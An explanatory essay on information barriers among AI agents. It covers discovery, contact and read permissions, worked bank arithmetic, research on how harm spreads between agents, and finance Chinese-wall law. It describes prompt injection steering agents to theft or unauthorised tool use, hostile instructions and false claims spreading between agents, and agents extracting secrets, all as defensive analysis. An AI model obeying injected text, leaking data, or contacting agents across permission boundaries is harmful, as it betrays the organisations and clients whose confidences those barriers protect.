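# Information barriers among AI agents: who may find and contact whom

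## What does it mean to hide one AI agent from another?

An information barrier among AI agents is a set of rules and controls that keeps some agents in a system from finding, contacting or learning about others. The term comes from finance, where firms have kept information barriers between departments since the late 1960s. Organisations that run many agents now face a similar problem, because agents can look for one another and exchange messages without a person arranging each contact. "Hiding" an agent can mean several different things, and a system that does one may not do the others.

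### Agents, directories and agent cards

An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks and can send messages to other programs. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), a survey of the security of such systems, lists five parts of an agent: a language model, a memory that persists between steps, a design pattern that structures the model's reasoning, tools through which the model acts on other software, and guardrails that limit those actions. An ordinary script follows a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent's model determines the steps as it works. This difference matters for information barriers because an engineer can list every program a script will contact by reading it, but nobody can do that for an agent that picks its collaborators as it goes.

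A directory, which many products call a registry, is a service that lists agents and answers queries about them. Directories are now ordinary commercial products. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, made its Agent Registry generally available on August 31, 2026 (AWS 2026). It offers search by keyword and by meaning, and it can automatically detect and record the agents that a customer runs on AWS's own agent platform. For each agent, a directory typically holds an agent card, which is a machine-readable description of the agent's name, skills, address and how to authenticate to it.

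Suppose a bank runs 12 agents. Four serve its advisory side, which helps clients buy and sell companies. Six serve its trading side, and two (compliance and translation) serve both. An advisory agent needs a French contract translated into English. It queries the directory for agents that translate legal French, and the directory returns the translation agent's card. The advisory agent takes the address and authentication method from the card and sends the translation agent a message with the contract attached.

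*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes what happens next under A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's April 2025 protocol for messages between agents. The translation agent may answer a request that takes little work with a single message. For longer work it opens a task, a record with its own identifier, which moves from "submitted" to "working" and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The task may pause until the advisory agent supplies more input or further authentication. The result, here the English contract, comes back as an "artifact". The translation agent stays opaque throughout, meaning the advisory agent sees its card, the task's progress and the result, but not its model, memory, tools or plan.

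The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes two ways to get that card without the directory. An agent can publish its card at a standard address on its own web domain, or a developer can write the card's details into the configuration of the agent that needs them. So an administrator who removes an agent from the directory blocks only one of the three ways to get its card.

### Four powers that systems can grant separately

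In the example, the advisory agent searched for other agents, retrieved the record of a particular one, and sent it a message. It did not read the contracts that the translation agent had prepared for the trading side. These are four separate powers: listing or searching agents (discovery), looking one up by its name or identifier, sending it a message, and reading its output beyond the replies addressed to the reader. The four need not come together, though they often do in practice, and people tend to treat them as one when they speak of "access" to an agent.

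The permission lists of cloud platforms show the difference between discovery and lookup. AWS, for example, defines separate permissions for listing approved records in its registry, searching them and retrieving an individual record. The list and search permissions apply to a whole registry, while the retrieve permission applies to a single record. An administrator can therefore allow lookup without discovery by letting an agent fetch a record whose identifier it already has, but not list or search the registry. The administrator can also let an agent list records but not retrieve them.

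A listed agent can also refuse all messages. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes a feature that lets running sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, exchange text. Claude uses one tool to list the sessions it can reach and another to send messages. If a user sets a session to refuse incoming messages, it drops them all but still appears in the listings of other sessions on the same machine, which don't show that it refuses messages. Being listed also doesn't give other sessions access to a session's work, because a message contains only the text that the sending Claude writes, not its conversation history or files.

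Conversely, an agent can be missing from every list and still take messages from whoever has its address. Custom GPTs, which are chatbots configured by users, are a simple example, although people rather than agents send the messages. A creator can share a GPT with anyone who has the link, and OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* notes that the store does not show GPTs shared that way. (OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* schedules their standard retirement for December 11, 2026.) OpenClaw, a system for running agents, allows a stricter arrangement between agents. According to its *Session tools*, an administrator can confine an agent's view to its own sessions and add a rule that lets it send messages to a particular other agent. The rule does not let the first agent read the other's sessions or watch them for changes.

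An auditor would need to read an agent's records without being able to message it. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* lists separate permissions for invoking an agent and getting a stored event on AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents, so a compliance program could have the second permission without the first. Of the four powers, reading probably exposes the most. For example, OpenClaw's tool for reading another session's history returns the text without masking secrets such as credentials.

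Default settings can remove the barriers between agents. OpenClaw's powers to list, search, read and message other sessions are separable in principle, but a session that runs outside a sandbox has all four by default. Unless an administrator changes the setting, it can use them across all the agents on the same gateway, the server that hosts them.

### Counting the pairs in the bank

With 12 agents, the bank has 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of asker and target. The order matters because one agent may be able to find another that cannot find it. For example, in a directory that Microsoft offered within Entra, its identity service, an agent with no registered identity could appear in other agents' searches but could not run its own.

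The bank bars advisory agents from finding or contacting trading agents, and vice versa. That forbids 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 ordered pairs and leaves 84.

| Asker | Advisory targets (4) | Trading targets (6) | Shared targets (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory (4) | 12 permitted | 24 forbidden | 8 permitted |
| Trading (6) | 24 forbidden | 30 permitted | 12 permitted |
| Shared (2) | 8 permitted | 12 permitted | 2 permitted |

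An agent's permitted set is the set of agents it may find and contact. An advisory agent's permitted set has 5 members (3 colleagues and the 2 shared agents), a trading agent's has 7, and compliance and translation can each reach all 11 others. Deciding each of the four powers separately for every pair would require 132 × 4 = 528 yes-or-no decisions, which is why real policies are written for groups rather than pairs. The table covers only direct contact. In each of the 48 forbidden pairs, the first agent can still reach the second in two permitted steps, through compliance or translation.

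A permitted set describes the barrier from the asker's end. Two rules describe it from the target's end. A visibility scope decides which askers can see a given agent in a directory, and a contact policy decides which agents may open a conversation with it. Microsoft's Entra registry had a visibility scope in the form of "collections". An administrator could, for example, group the human-resources agents so that only members of the group could discover one another. (Microsoft's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365* (2026) announced the retirement of the Entra pages for collections from May 1, 2026, in favour of a newer product.) Microsoft's description of collections, "Who can be seen and communicated", combines the two rules, even though the same documentation has separate access policies to determine whether one agent can reach another.

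If an agent's visibility scope is wider than its contact policy, some agents can find it but not contact it, which wastes their effort and shows them something they perhaps should not have seen. If the scope is narrower, the agent looks hidden but still accepts messages from anyone who has its address. The second mismatch seems worse, because an administrator who inspects the directory will find nothing wrong.

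Default deny means refusing anything that no rule expressly permits. If the bank adds a thirteenth agent, default deny keeps all 24 new pairs closed until somebody writes a rule for it. An existence leak is any response that lets an asker tell that a hidden agent exists. For example, if looking up a hidden agent's name returns "forbidden" but looking up a made-up name returns "not found", the asker can tell that the hidden agent's name is real.

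*Why AI Agents Need Unlisted Numbers*, a post in which the developer VIZMUT labs promotes its own specification, compares hiding an agent to having an unlisted telephone number. It says authentication comes too late to hide an agent, because the caller has already found it by then. That is a fair point about agents with public cards. But the post goes too far in claiming that nobody has solved the problem of who should be able to find an agent, since the A2A Project's documentation already describes registries that return different cards, or less detail, depending on who asks.

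### Whom the barrier is meant to stop

Agents probably ask across a barrier most often because they are too helpful. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can message another session without any request from the user, for instance after a change that affects the other session's work. In the bank, a trading agent that lacks some figure on a shipping company might search for an agent with shipping expertise, find one on the advisory side, and ask. Neither agent intends harm, but the advisory side learns from the question what the traders are looking at, and the traders may learn much more from the answer. Leaving the advisory side out of such an agent's search results will usually be enough, because the agent contacts only those its search returns.

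Leaving an agent out of the directory does not help much against another agent that acts on hostile text. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its original ones. Wibowo and Polyzos list data theft and unauthorised tool use among the results. The hostile text can supply the exact name and address of an agent to contact, so the contact policy has to block the message whatever the directory shows. The barrier also cannot consist of instructions to the model. Anthropic sensibly instructs Claude never to ask another session for an action that its own permissions block, but hostile text can lead a model to disregard this sort of instruction. Wibowo and Polyzos conclude that prompt-level security is insufficient and that some check outside the model is necessary.

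Agents of rival clients pose a different problem, because their clients' interests can conflict even when every agent works correctly. Suppose two of the bank's clients want to buy the same company and each sends an agent into the bank's system. Even learning that the other agent exists can matter, since a bidder would benefit from knowing whether it has competition. Wibowo and Polyzos distinguish closed systems, which run under unified control, from open ones, which bring together agents from many developers. Rival agents can meet in either, but in an open system no single operator can reconfigure all the agents to fix the problem.

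An outsider with a stolen credential is the hardest to deal with, because they will pass every identity check. A barrier can still limit the damage to the permitted set of the agent whose credential was stolen. In the bank, that set contains 5 agents for an advisory credential, 7 for a trading credential, and all 11 others for the compliance or translation credential, so those two shared agents should be guarded most closely. The risk of stolen credentials is also a reason to have a separate rule for the power to read, since an agent that can read unmasked transcripts may find credentials in them and use those to reach the permitted sets of other agents.

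### When the name is the secret

Suppose one of the bank's four advisory agents models a bid for a listed company, Norvik Lines, and is named "norvik-bid-model". A trading agent that lists the directory can tell from the name that a bid is being prepared, without contacting the advisory agent. Anyone who buys Norvik shares before the bid is announced can profit.

Something very like this has happened with documents. Matthew Kluger was a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, which advises companies on mergers. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2012), alleged in a civil complaint that from around April 2006 he searched the firm's computer network for documents showing that a client was about to take part in a merger or similar deal. According to ABA Journal's *BigLaw Attorney in Insider-Trade Case Didn't Open Firm Docs*, prosecutors said that he worked out the pending deals from the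 titles and left the documents unopened to avoid attracting auditors' attention. Law360's *USA v. BAUER et al* records his guilty plea in December 2011. SEC's *Matthew H. Kluger and Garrett D. Bauer* (2012) puts the case at $32 million, with trading ahead of at least 11 merger announcements. The claim that he used only titles comes from prosecutors, and his plea to passing on confidential information does not by itself establish it. Still, the method is plausible, and a control that watched only for opened files would have missed it.

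The bank should use a code name, but that may not be enough. Wilson Sonsini used code names on its sensitive documents, and according to prosecutors, Kluger identified the deals anyway. An agent card is harder to disguise than a document title because it also includes a description, a list of skills and often sample requests. Ghumare points out that other agents read the skills to decide whether to send work at all. If the bank makes the skills vague enough to conceal a bid for a shipping company, the other three advisory agents will have trouble finding the agent they are supposed to use. The bank can keep the card informative for them only if the directory hides the whole entry, and any sign that it exists, from the trading side.

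## What does limiting contact between agents prevent, and what does it cost?

The bank keeps its advisory and trading agents apart to protect secrets such as the Norvik bid. Limiting contact also restricts what else can pass between them, including false information and hostile instructions. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) as sorting the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and listing network effects and information asymmetries among the factors behind them. An information barrier limits network effects but increases information asymmetries, since it deliberately leaves some agents less informed so that trouble in one part of the network does not reach the rest. Whether a barrier is worthwhile depends on how readily harm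 would spread without it and how much useful work it prevents.

### How fast harm spreads without a barrier

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. In each round, a random half of the agents each put a question to one agent from the other half. The researchers placed an altered image in one agent's memory and did not intervene again. After 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were producing harmful questions and answers. Adding agents gives little protection, because the number of rounds needed for the image to spread grows only with the logarithm of the population. By the paper's formula, if every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. The result is best read as a worst case, because any agent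 in the simulation could meet any other and LLaVA-1.5 is long out of date.

Hostile instructions can spread between agents in a similar way. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, built pipelines of agents on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first agent read a document containing hostile instructions, and the later agents worked on its output. In some pipelines every agent saw the full message history, while in others each agent saw only part of what earlier agents had written. Attacks that copied themselves from agent to agent succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, because the attack ended if any agent failed to pass the instructions on. Of the early experiments, this one comes closest to testing a barrier, and the effect is modest.

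Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents in which random pairs held conversations. Starting from one affected agent, the instructions reached every agent by turn 4.7 in the smallest town and, judging from the paper's figures, by about turn 11 in the largest. But in runs where the agents' memory systems did not rank the hostile text as important, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero, presumably because agents stopped retrieving it.

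### Does the shape of the network matter?

*NetSafe* (2024) compared networks of different shapes. In the final version, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had groups of six GPT-4o-mini agents answer questions over ten rounds of discussion. One agent in each group argued for false answers, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the other five.

| Network | Agents the attacker messages | Facts, first answer | Facts, after 10 rounds | Mathematics, after 10 rounds |
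|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 83.7% |
| Cycle | 2 | 93.9% | 78.2% | 83.9% |
| Binary tree | 2 | 93.9% | 75.0% | 83.0% |
| Star | 5 | 95.0% | 66.8% | 84.8% |
| Complete | 5 | 94.1% | 80.4% | 85.8% |

Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that more connected networks are more vulnerable. The complete network, in which every agent hears every other, has the most links, yet it beat the star network by almost 14 points on facts. It also came first on mathematics, though the differences there are probably too small to mean much.

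The attacker's position explains the pattern better. The paper's centrality scores imply that the attacker sat at the end of the chain, where it could message one agent, and at the hub of the star, where it could message all five. They also imply that the "star" had a ring joining its outer agents, so each outer agent heard from the attacker and two honest agents. In the complete network, each honest agent heard from the attacker and four honest ones. So an agent seems to be most at risk when it hears from a bad source and has few others to check it against. A barrier at the bank can therefore do harm if it removes honest contacts and leaves a compromised one.

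Not everything spread between agents. Agents asked to identify biased statements were right almost every time, whatever the network. In a separate test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, five hostile agents surrounded one normal agent. The normal agent's output scored 0.097 for toxicity, while the attackers' averaged 0.920. Models already refuse crude content of this kind, but they are much less resistant to a plausible false fact, and a trading agent's polite question about a shipping company would not look harmful either.

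### The arithmetic of spread

Whether harm spreads or dies out depends on how many new cases each affected agent causes, which is the number of agents it contacts while affected times the chance that each contact passes the harm on. If this number is below one, each generation of cases is on average smaller than the last, and the spread dies out. If it is above one, the spread tends to grow until few unaffected agents remain.

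In the *Agent Smith* model, an affected agent recovers in each round with probability γ, so it stays affected for 1/γ rounds on average. It asks a question in half of those rounds, and each question passes the image on with probability β. Early in the spread, when almost every agent it meets is unaffected, it causes β/(2γ) new cases on average. The spread dies out if β ≤ 2γ, the condition Gu and colleagues derive. Otherwise, the share of agents carrying the image settles at 1 − 2γ/β. For example, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.1, each case causes 2.5 others at first, and 60% of the agents end up carrying the image.

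In the bank example, assume that an affected agent messages every agent in its permitted set once. Without a barrier, each agent has 11 contacts, so harm spreads if the chance of passing it on per contact exceeds 1 in 11, or 9.1%. With the barrier, the 12 agents have 7 contacts on average, but the threshold depends on a slightly higher number, about 7.5, because the best-connected agents, compliance and translation, are the most likely to be affected and also affect the most others. This number is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of permitted contacts, a measure that *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses for the same purpose. The threshold therefore rises to 1 in 7.5, or about 13.3%.

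If the chance of transmission per contact is 10%, the barrier lowers the number of new cases per affected agent from 1.1 to 0.75, which stops a spread that would otherwise grow. At 15%, the number falls from 1.65 to 1.13, so the barrier only slows the spread. Below 9.1%, the spread would die out even without the barrier.

Harm can still cross between the sides through the two shared agents. If each contact has a 10% chance of passing on harm, an affected advisory agent would directly affect an average of 0.6 trading agents without the barrier. With the barrier, it would affect an average of 0.12 through the shared agents. At a 50% chance, the averages are 3 without the barrier and 2.6 with it. The barrier matters less when harm passes more readily between agents, unless the shared agents filter what they pass on. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* advises customers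 to divide agents into trust zones and claims that this contains the impact of an affected agent to its own zone. AWS gives no measurements, and the claim would be false for the bank if harm could travel through its shared agents.

Shared memory can make the count of contacts misleading. If an affected agent writes to a store that all 12 agents read, it has in effect contacted the other 11, even if the contact policy bars it from messaging most of them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey, treats shared memory as a high risk in its own right, because an attacker can plant material there and later use it to steal data or take control. The survey adds that the damage is much harder to undo once memory and several connected agents are involved.

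The threshold of one new case per affected agent is also less sharp in a small group than in a large population. Niu and colleagues ran 21,000 simulated spreads among 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven agents took up a false claim. In networks with an expected 0.64 new cases per affected agent, 4.6% of runs became outbreaks, compared with 19.6% at 1.20. A bank that gets the number below one should still expect an occasional cluster of cases, and a number somewhat above one does not make an outbreak certain.

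A barrier's effect also depends on whether it removes messages or redirects them. Niu and colleagues show that if every agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, the threshold for spread doesn't depend on the number of contacts. An advisory agent that divides 20 messages a day among 5 agents would then be about as likely to start a spread as one that divides them among 11. The barrier still determines where the harm goes first, but it lowers the number of new cases only if agents send fewer messages in total.

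### Testing the arithmetic with a newer model

Niu and colleagues tested their theory on six copies of grok-4.3, a model from xAI. In 36 invented tasks, they gave one copy a false claim and counted how many of its direct contacts adopted it. On average, 0.667 contacts adopted the claim when the copy had 2 contacts, 1.333 when it had 4, and 1.667 when it had 5. The chance per contact was one-third in every network, so the number of adoptions rose in proportion to the number of contacts.

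The experiment's design fixed the one-third in advance, so the result is a weaker confirmation than it looks. Each agent had its own source of information with a stated reliability, and the false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. Two of the six agents had sources below that figure, and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. In the 12 tasks run to the end, the false report reached an average of 20% of the other agents in the sparsest network and 33% in both denser ones. The 33% is a ceiling, reached when every agent that the set-up allowed to be persuaded is persuaded. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested instruction-following and did not estimate how readily models adopt one another's errors.

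The bank would most need to know that chance, but none of these experiments measures it for deployed agents. The experiments also fix how often agents contact each other. In *NetSafe*, each agent passes its latest answer to all its neighbours in every round, whether or not they need it. A deployed agent may message one colleague fifty times in a day and another never, and a permission check or a human may intervene before a bad message has any consequences. The simulations can show that one network spreads harm more than another under constant contact, but not how many incidents a barrier would prevent in a year.

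### Leaks of private data

The experiment most relevant to the bank tested whether one agent could extract secrets from another. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a group of four to six a document containing invented personal details, and another agent tried to extract them over ten rounds of shared work. They measured the share of the 104 details that the attacker recovered, comparing six networks and four models.

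| Model, six agents | Complete network | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.3% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.3% | 4.1% |

The chain leaked less than the complete network with each model, though with GPT-4o-mini the difference is well within the variation between runs. The model affected leakage more than the network did. Replacing Llama with GPT-4o in the complete network cut leakage by more than four-fifths, while keeping Llama and switching to a chain cut it by about half. An organisation that can make only one of these changes should probably change the model.

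Attackers recovered much less of the secret when they were farther from the agent holding it. In a chain of six Llama agents with the secret at one end, an attacker next to the target recovered 21.8% of the details. The figure fell to 13.5% at two steps, 6.4% at three, 3.5% at four, and 1.3% at the far end. Most of the leakage occurred in the first two or three rounds, so a barrier that an administrator puts up after noticing a leak will usually come too late.

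The star network most resembles the bank's arrangement because its outer agents can reach one another only through a hub, which corresponds to the bank's shared agents. An outer attacker in this network recovered 12.8% of another outer agent's details. When Liu and colleagues added direct links between neighbouring outer agents, the attacker recovered 25.3%, although this figure varied widely between runs. Removing the direct links therefore seems to halve the leakage, with the other half still passing through the hub. The hub was the worst place for a secret or an attacker. An outer attacker recovered 30.8% of the details when the hub held them, and an attacker at the hub recovered 26.0% from an outer agent.

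Dates, times and places leaked most often, names much less often, and regulated identifiers such as social security numbers almost never. This is a concern for the advisory side because the date of an announcement or the location of a meeting can give away a deal, and nothing obvious marks either as sensitive.

### When separation makes agents less safe

Most of the evidence so far favours fewer contacts. Hagag and colleagues studied a different danger, in which a malicious user asks a group of agents to do something harmful. They tested 13 arrangements of agents on browser, desktop and coding tasks. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when four specialists divided the work.

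| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star: a coordinator directs the specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain: each specialist hands on to the next | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh: all the agents communicate directly | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

No arrangement was safest in every case. The mesh, which has the most contact, was the only one safer than a single agent on browser tasks. Hagag and colleagues suggest that each agent in the mesh could see the whole request and refuse it, whereas the star's specialists received small instructions that looked innocent on their own. If the bank hides the purpose of a task from the translation agent, it also keeps that agent from noticing if the purpose is illegal.

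The experiment is a reason to avoid separating agents that share a task, unless at least one of them sees enough to judge the whole task. It is not an argument against a barrier between the advisory and trading sides, because agents on those two sides would not normally share a task. Nothing spread from agent to agent in the experiment, so it does not show that separation helps hostile instructions spread. Dividing up work may also be less risky with newer models, since GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the researchers divided the roles.

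Other researchers combine limits on contact with other defences, or change those limits as the agents work, so their results are harder to apply to a fixed barrier. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four architectural defences in a six-agent system cut the success rate of injected instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%, across 14 kinds of attack. That is the combined effect of all four, so it doesn't show how much limiting contact contributed. In *TopoSHIELD*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the network in response to risk while the agents are running. They report 58% less toxic output with GPT-4o, and the agents still succeeded at over 90% of their tasks. Changing the network this way suits harmful content better than secrets, because closing a link after a secret has crossed it doesn't undo the leak.

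### The cost in accuracy and lost work

Agents that talk to fewer others have fewer chances to find their mistakes. Niu and colleagues quantify this with a simple model in which each agent forms an opinion that is right with some fixed probability, collects one opinion from each contact, and goes with the majority. If each opinion is right 65% of the time and independent of the rest, an agent needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time.

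The same calculation for the bank gives an agent with 11 contacts an accuracy of 85%. With the barrier, a trading agent with 7 contacts would reach 80% and an advisory agent with 5 would reach 76%. The true loss is probably smaller. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their opinions are not independent and extra ones add less. Trading agents may also know little that would help with an advisory question.

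Accuracy and containment can be incompatible. Suppose each affected agent in a group of 32 causes an average of 0.08 new cases per contact. The 16 contacts needed for 90% accuracy would then produce 1.28 new cases, so no network could meet the accuracy target and keep new cases per affected agent below one. At 0.02 per contact the conflict disappears, since even contact with all 31 other agents produces only 0.62. In theory, then, making each agent better at rejecting false claims is better than cutting contacts, where an organisation has the choice. This does not protect secrets, since an agent that checks every claim it receives may still reveal what it knows.

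Some reduction in contact seems to do little harm. Niu and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues (2024), in which agents debating over a sparse network kept their accuracy in the settings tested and used fewer tokens, the units of text that model providers usually charge by. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2025), who found that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors and still pass on useful information. In the bank, if every agent read one message from every permitted agent in each round, the barrier would reduce the messages from 132 to 84, or by 36%. But the researchers chose their sparse networks to suit the task. A bank draws its barrier to satisfy a legal or commercial duty, so there is no reason to expect the links it removes to be the redundant ones.

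Hagag and colleagues also measured success on ordinary tasks while varying how much of one another's work the agents could read. On 42 browser tasks, the mesh completed 81.0% when each agent kept a private memory and 97.6% when all shared a full record of actions and reasoning. The star completed 97.6% with private memories and 95.2% with a shared one. On coding tasks, sharing raised the mesh's success rate from 54% to 62% and lowered the star's from 48% to 38%. Agents apparently need to see one another's work when they have no coordinator, but it may only distract them when they have one. Denying agents the power to read should therefore reduce the bank's success rate least where a coordinator already hands out the work.

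When agents are hidden, work can fail or get done twice because an agent could not find the right collaborator. This is the drawback most specific to hiding agents, but none of these experiments measures it, because the researchers gave every agent its contacts at the start. In the bank, a trading agent that cannot find the translation agent might produce a poor translation itself, or its developers might build a second translator without knowing of the first. The bank could estimate how often this happens from its own records, by counting the searches that returned nothing useful and checking how many a hidden agent could have served.

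## What do information barriers in finance require, and do they hold?

Information barriers at securities firms, often called Chinese walls, began as a response to a scandal. Legislators and judges later set standards for them, and economists have tried to measure whether information leaks through them.

### The Merrill Lynch case

In June 1966 Merrill Lynch, the world's largest brokerage house, expected to underwrite a bond issue by Douglas Aircraft, that is, to arrange the sale of the bonds to investors. Through this work it learned that Douglas's earnings would be lower. Time magazine reported that the SEC's staff accused Merrill Lynch of passing the news to 15 of its largest customers, who sold their Douglas stock just before the price plunged. Thousands of small investors heard nothing. According to SEC papers, the alleged sales took place in a single week, from about June 20 to June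 24.

Merrill Lynch protested its innocence but later settled, promising to adopt procedures that would stop its underwriting staff from passing confidential information to the staff who dealt with investors. The SEC accepted the settlement in November 1968. A hearing examiner also found that investors who had received the news and sold Douglas stock broke the antifraud rules or helped others break them, and the SEC took up that decision for review. In January 1969 an SEC speaker said that the limits on using inside information cover any employee who learns it and at least those outsiders whom the company entrusts with it.

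A firm that both advises companies and serves investors has conflicting duties. Varn, in *The Multi-Service Securities Firm and the Chinese Wall*, distinguishes its duty to keep a company's confidences from its duties to the investing public and to its own retail customers. Suppose the firm's advisory side learns that Norvik Lines is close to bankruptcy while a broker on the trading side is recommending Norvik shares. Warning the broker would betray Norvik's confidence, but keeping quiet would let a customer buy bad shares on the firm's advice. A barrier protects the confidence by preventing the warning, so the customer bears the loss.

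### What the rules require

Congress made the practice a legal duty in the Insider Trading and Securities Fraud Enforcement Act of 1988. According to Mondaq's *SEC charges broker dealer for failure to protect against insider trading*, broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) have since had to establish, maintain and enforce written policies to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information, meaning nonpublic information important enough to affect an investor's decision. The duty is now Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers*. For investment advisers, the U.S. Code's *15 USC 80b4a* requires policies "reasonably designed" to prevent such misuse, given the nature of the business.

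Neither duty requires a wall, so a small firm with one line of business may need much less than a large bank. But writing a policy isn't enough if the firm doesn't enforce it. In the case Mondaq describes, a broker used a customer's confidential information to buy shares in a company that a private equity firm was acquiring. The SEC charged the broker with insider trading and separately charged his employer, which settled, with failing to establish, maintain and enforce adequate policies.

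Under the UK rule, by contrast, firms benefit from keeping a barrier. The rule appears in *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. It defines a Chinese wall as an arrangement under which one part of a business withholds information from another part's clients, or does not use it for them. A firm that establishes and maintains one may keep the information from those clients and may let its staff keep it from colleagues. The firm then has a defence if the FCA or a client complains that it should have disclosed or used the information. The FCA also does not treat people on the other side of the wall as knowing the information withheld from them.

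This solves the broker's problem, at least for the bank. The advisory side's knowledge that Norvik is failing does not count as the broker's knowledge, so the bank does not breach a rule that depends on what the broker knew. However, the bank must maintain the wall, and the FCA defines "maintains" to include taking reasonable steps to keep the wall effective and adequately monitored. These duties look stable. The FCA's *Client categorisation and conflicts of interest* (2025) proposed to shorten the surrounding conflict rules without changing firms' obligations. Travers Smith's *Consummate Professionals* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the final rules, says they make no substantive change to those obligations.

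### A stricter test from the House of Lords

In *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that reasonable steps were not enough. The judgment describes an unusually thorough barrier that still failed.

KPMG, one of the five largest accountancy firms in the world, spent 18 months investigating a lawsuit for Prince Jefri, the Sultan of Brunei's youngest brother. It learned what he owned, where he kept it and which companies he held it through. 168 of its people worked on assignments for him. In July 1998, about two months after that work ended, the Brunei Investment Agency hired KPMG to trace money that had left its funds while the prince was its chairman. The investigation might well lead to legal proceedings against him. KPMG did not tell him about it or ask for his consent.

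KPMG let staff join the new project only after they confirmed that they held no confidential information about the prince. They did most of the work in Brunei, and the rest in a locked-down room in a different building from the department that had served him. The project had separate file servers. KPMG deleted the electronic records of the earlier work from its own servers, and its solicitors held the paper records. The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project and then tried to contact everyone who had worked for the prince. The 146 people they reached all said that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. The solicitors could not trace another 23. Of the roughly 50 people on the new project, 11 had done some work for the prince, but KPMG maintained that none of the 11 knew anything confidential.

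The Lords stopped KPMG from continuing. According to The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999), they held that a court will intervene unless it is satisfied that there is no risk of disclosure. Lord Millett, who gave the main speech, explained that the risk must be real and not fanciful, but need not be substantial. Lord Hope justified so strict a test on the ground that a former client may find it very hard to prove afterwards how information got out, who received it and what harm followed. He concluded that everything is likely to depend on the measures in place beforehand.

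Lord Millett objected to KPMG's barrier largely because the firm had set it up for the occasion, inside a single department. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) quotes him as saying that a wall should be an established part of the firm's structure and not depend on evidence sworn for the purpose by its staff. The article reports that the judgment called for physically separate departments, with separate dining areas, and that experts doubted whether forensic accounting departments could comply. His suspicion is understandable, because a memo does not stop people from talking when they have worked together for years and will again. He objected even though the court accepted that KPMG had long experience of running such barriers, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999).

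Within months the High Court read this requirement more loosely. In a case against another accountancy firm, Robson Rhodes, Mr Justice Laddie (1999) took Lord Millett to mean only that a permanent wall is more likely to work than an improvised one. On his reading, a firm can rely on a new barrier, but it must still show that the barrier works. He attached a detailed information barrier to his order. His reading seems the better one, particularly for software, where an engineer can build a new barrier as strong as an old one.

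### Crossing the wall, and standing above it

The official notes to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the statute behind the UK rule, describe Chinese walls as barriers made of procedures, systems, management and physical separation. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2023) lists three minimum elements for US firms: written policies, procedures for crossing the wall, and restricted and watch lists.

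Bankers call the departments that regularly hold inside information the private side, and the traders, salespeople and research analysts the public side. Some staff, described as "above the wall", have to see both. Senior managers need this access to run the whole firm, and compliance officers need to know what information is secret so they can catch leaks. These people can do more damage than anyone else, so a careful firm keeps them away from individual trading decisions and monitors their personal trading.

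The bank's compliance agent sits above the wall in this sense. Its translation agent handles documents from both sides but doesn't need to sit above the wall, because its job never requires comparing one side's documents with the other's. The bank could run a separate copy for each side and lose only some convenience.

Sometimes the private side needs help from somebody on the public side. Suppose the team preparing the Norvik bid wants the opinion of a shipping specialist who works with the traders. The team first asks compliance, giving the specialist's name and a reason, and tells the specialist nothing yet. Compliance checks that the need is genuine and usually gets approval from the specialist's manager, who may not learn the details. It then records the time at which the specialist crosses to the private side, and tells him that he is about to receive inside information and must stop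 trading or giving advice on Norvik. The team explains the deal only after these steps. He returns to ordinary work when the information becomes public or out of date.

The order of these steps matters because if the team described the deal while asking for help, a specialist who refused would already know the secret. An agent makes the same mistake when it sends a colleague the full problem to ask whether the colleague can help.

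### The restricted list and the watch list

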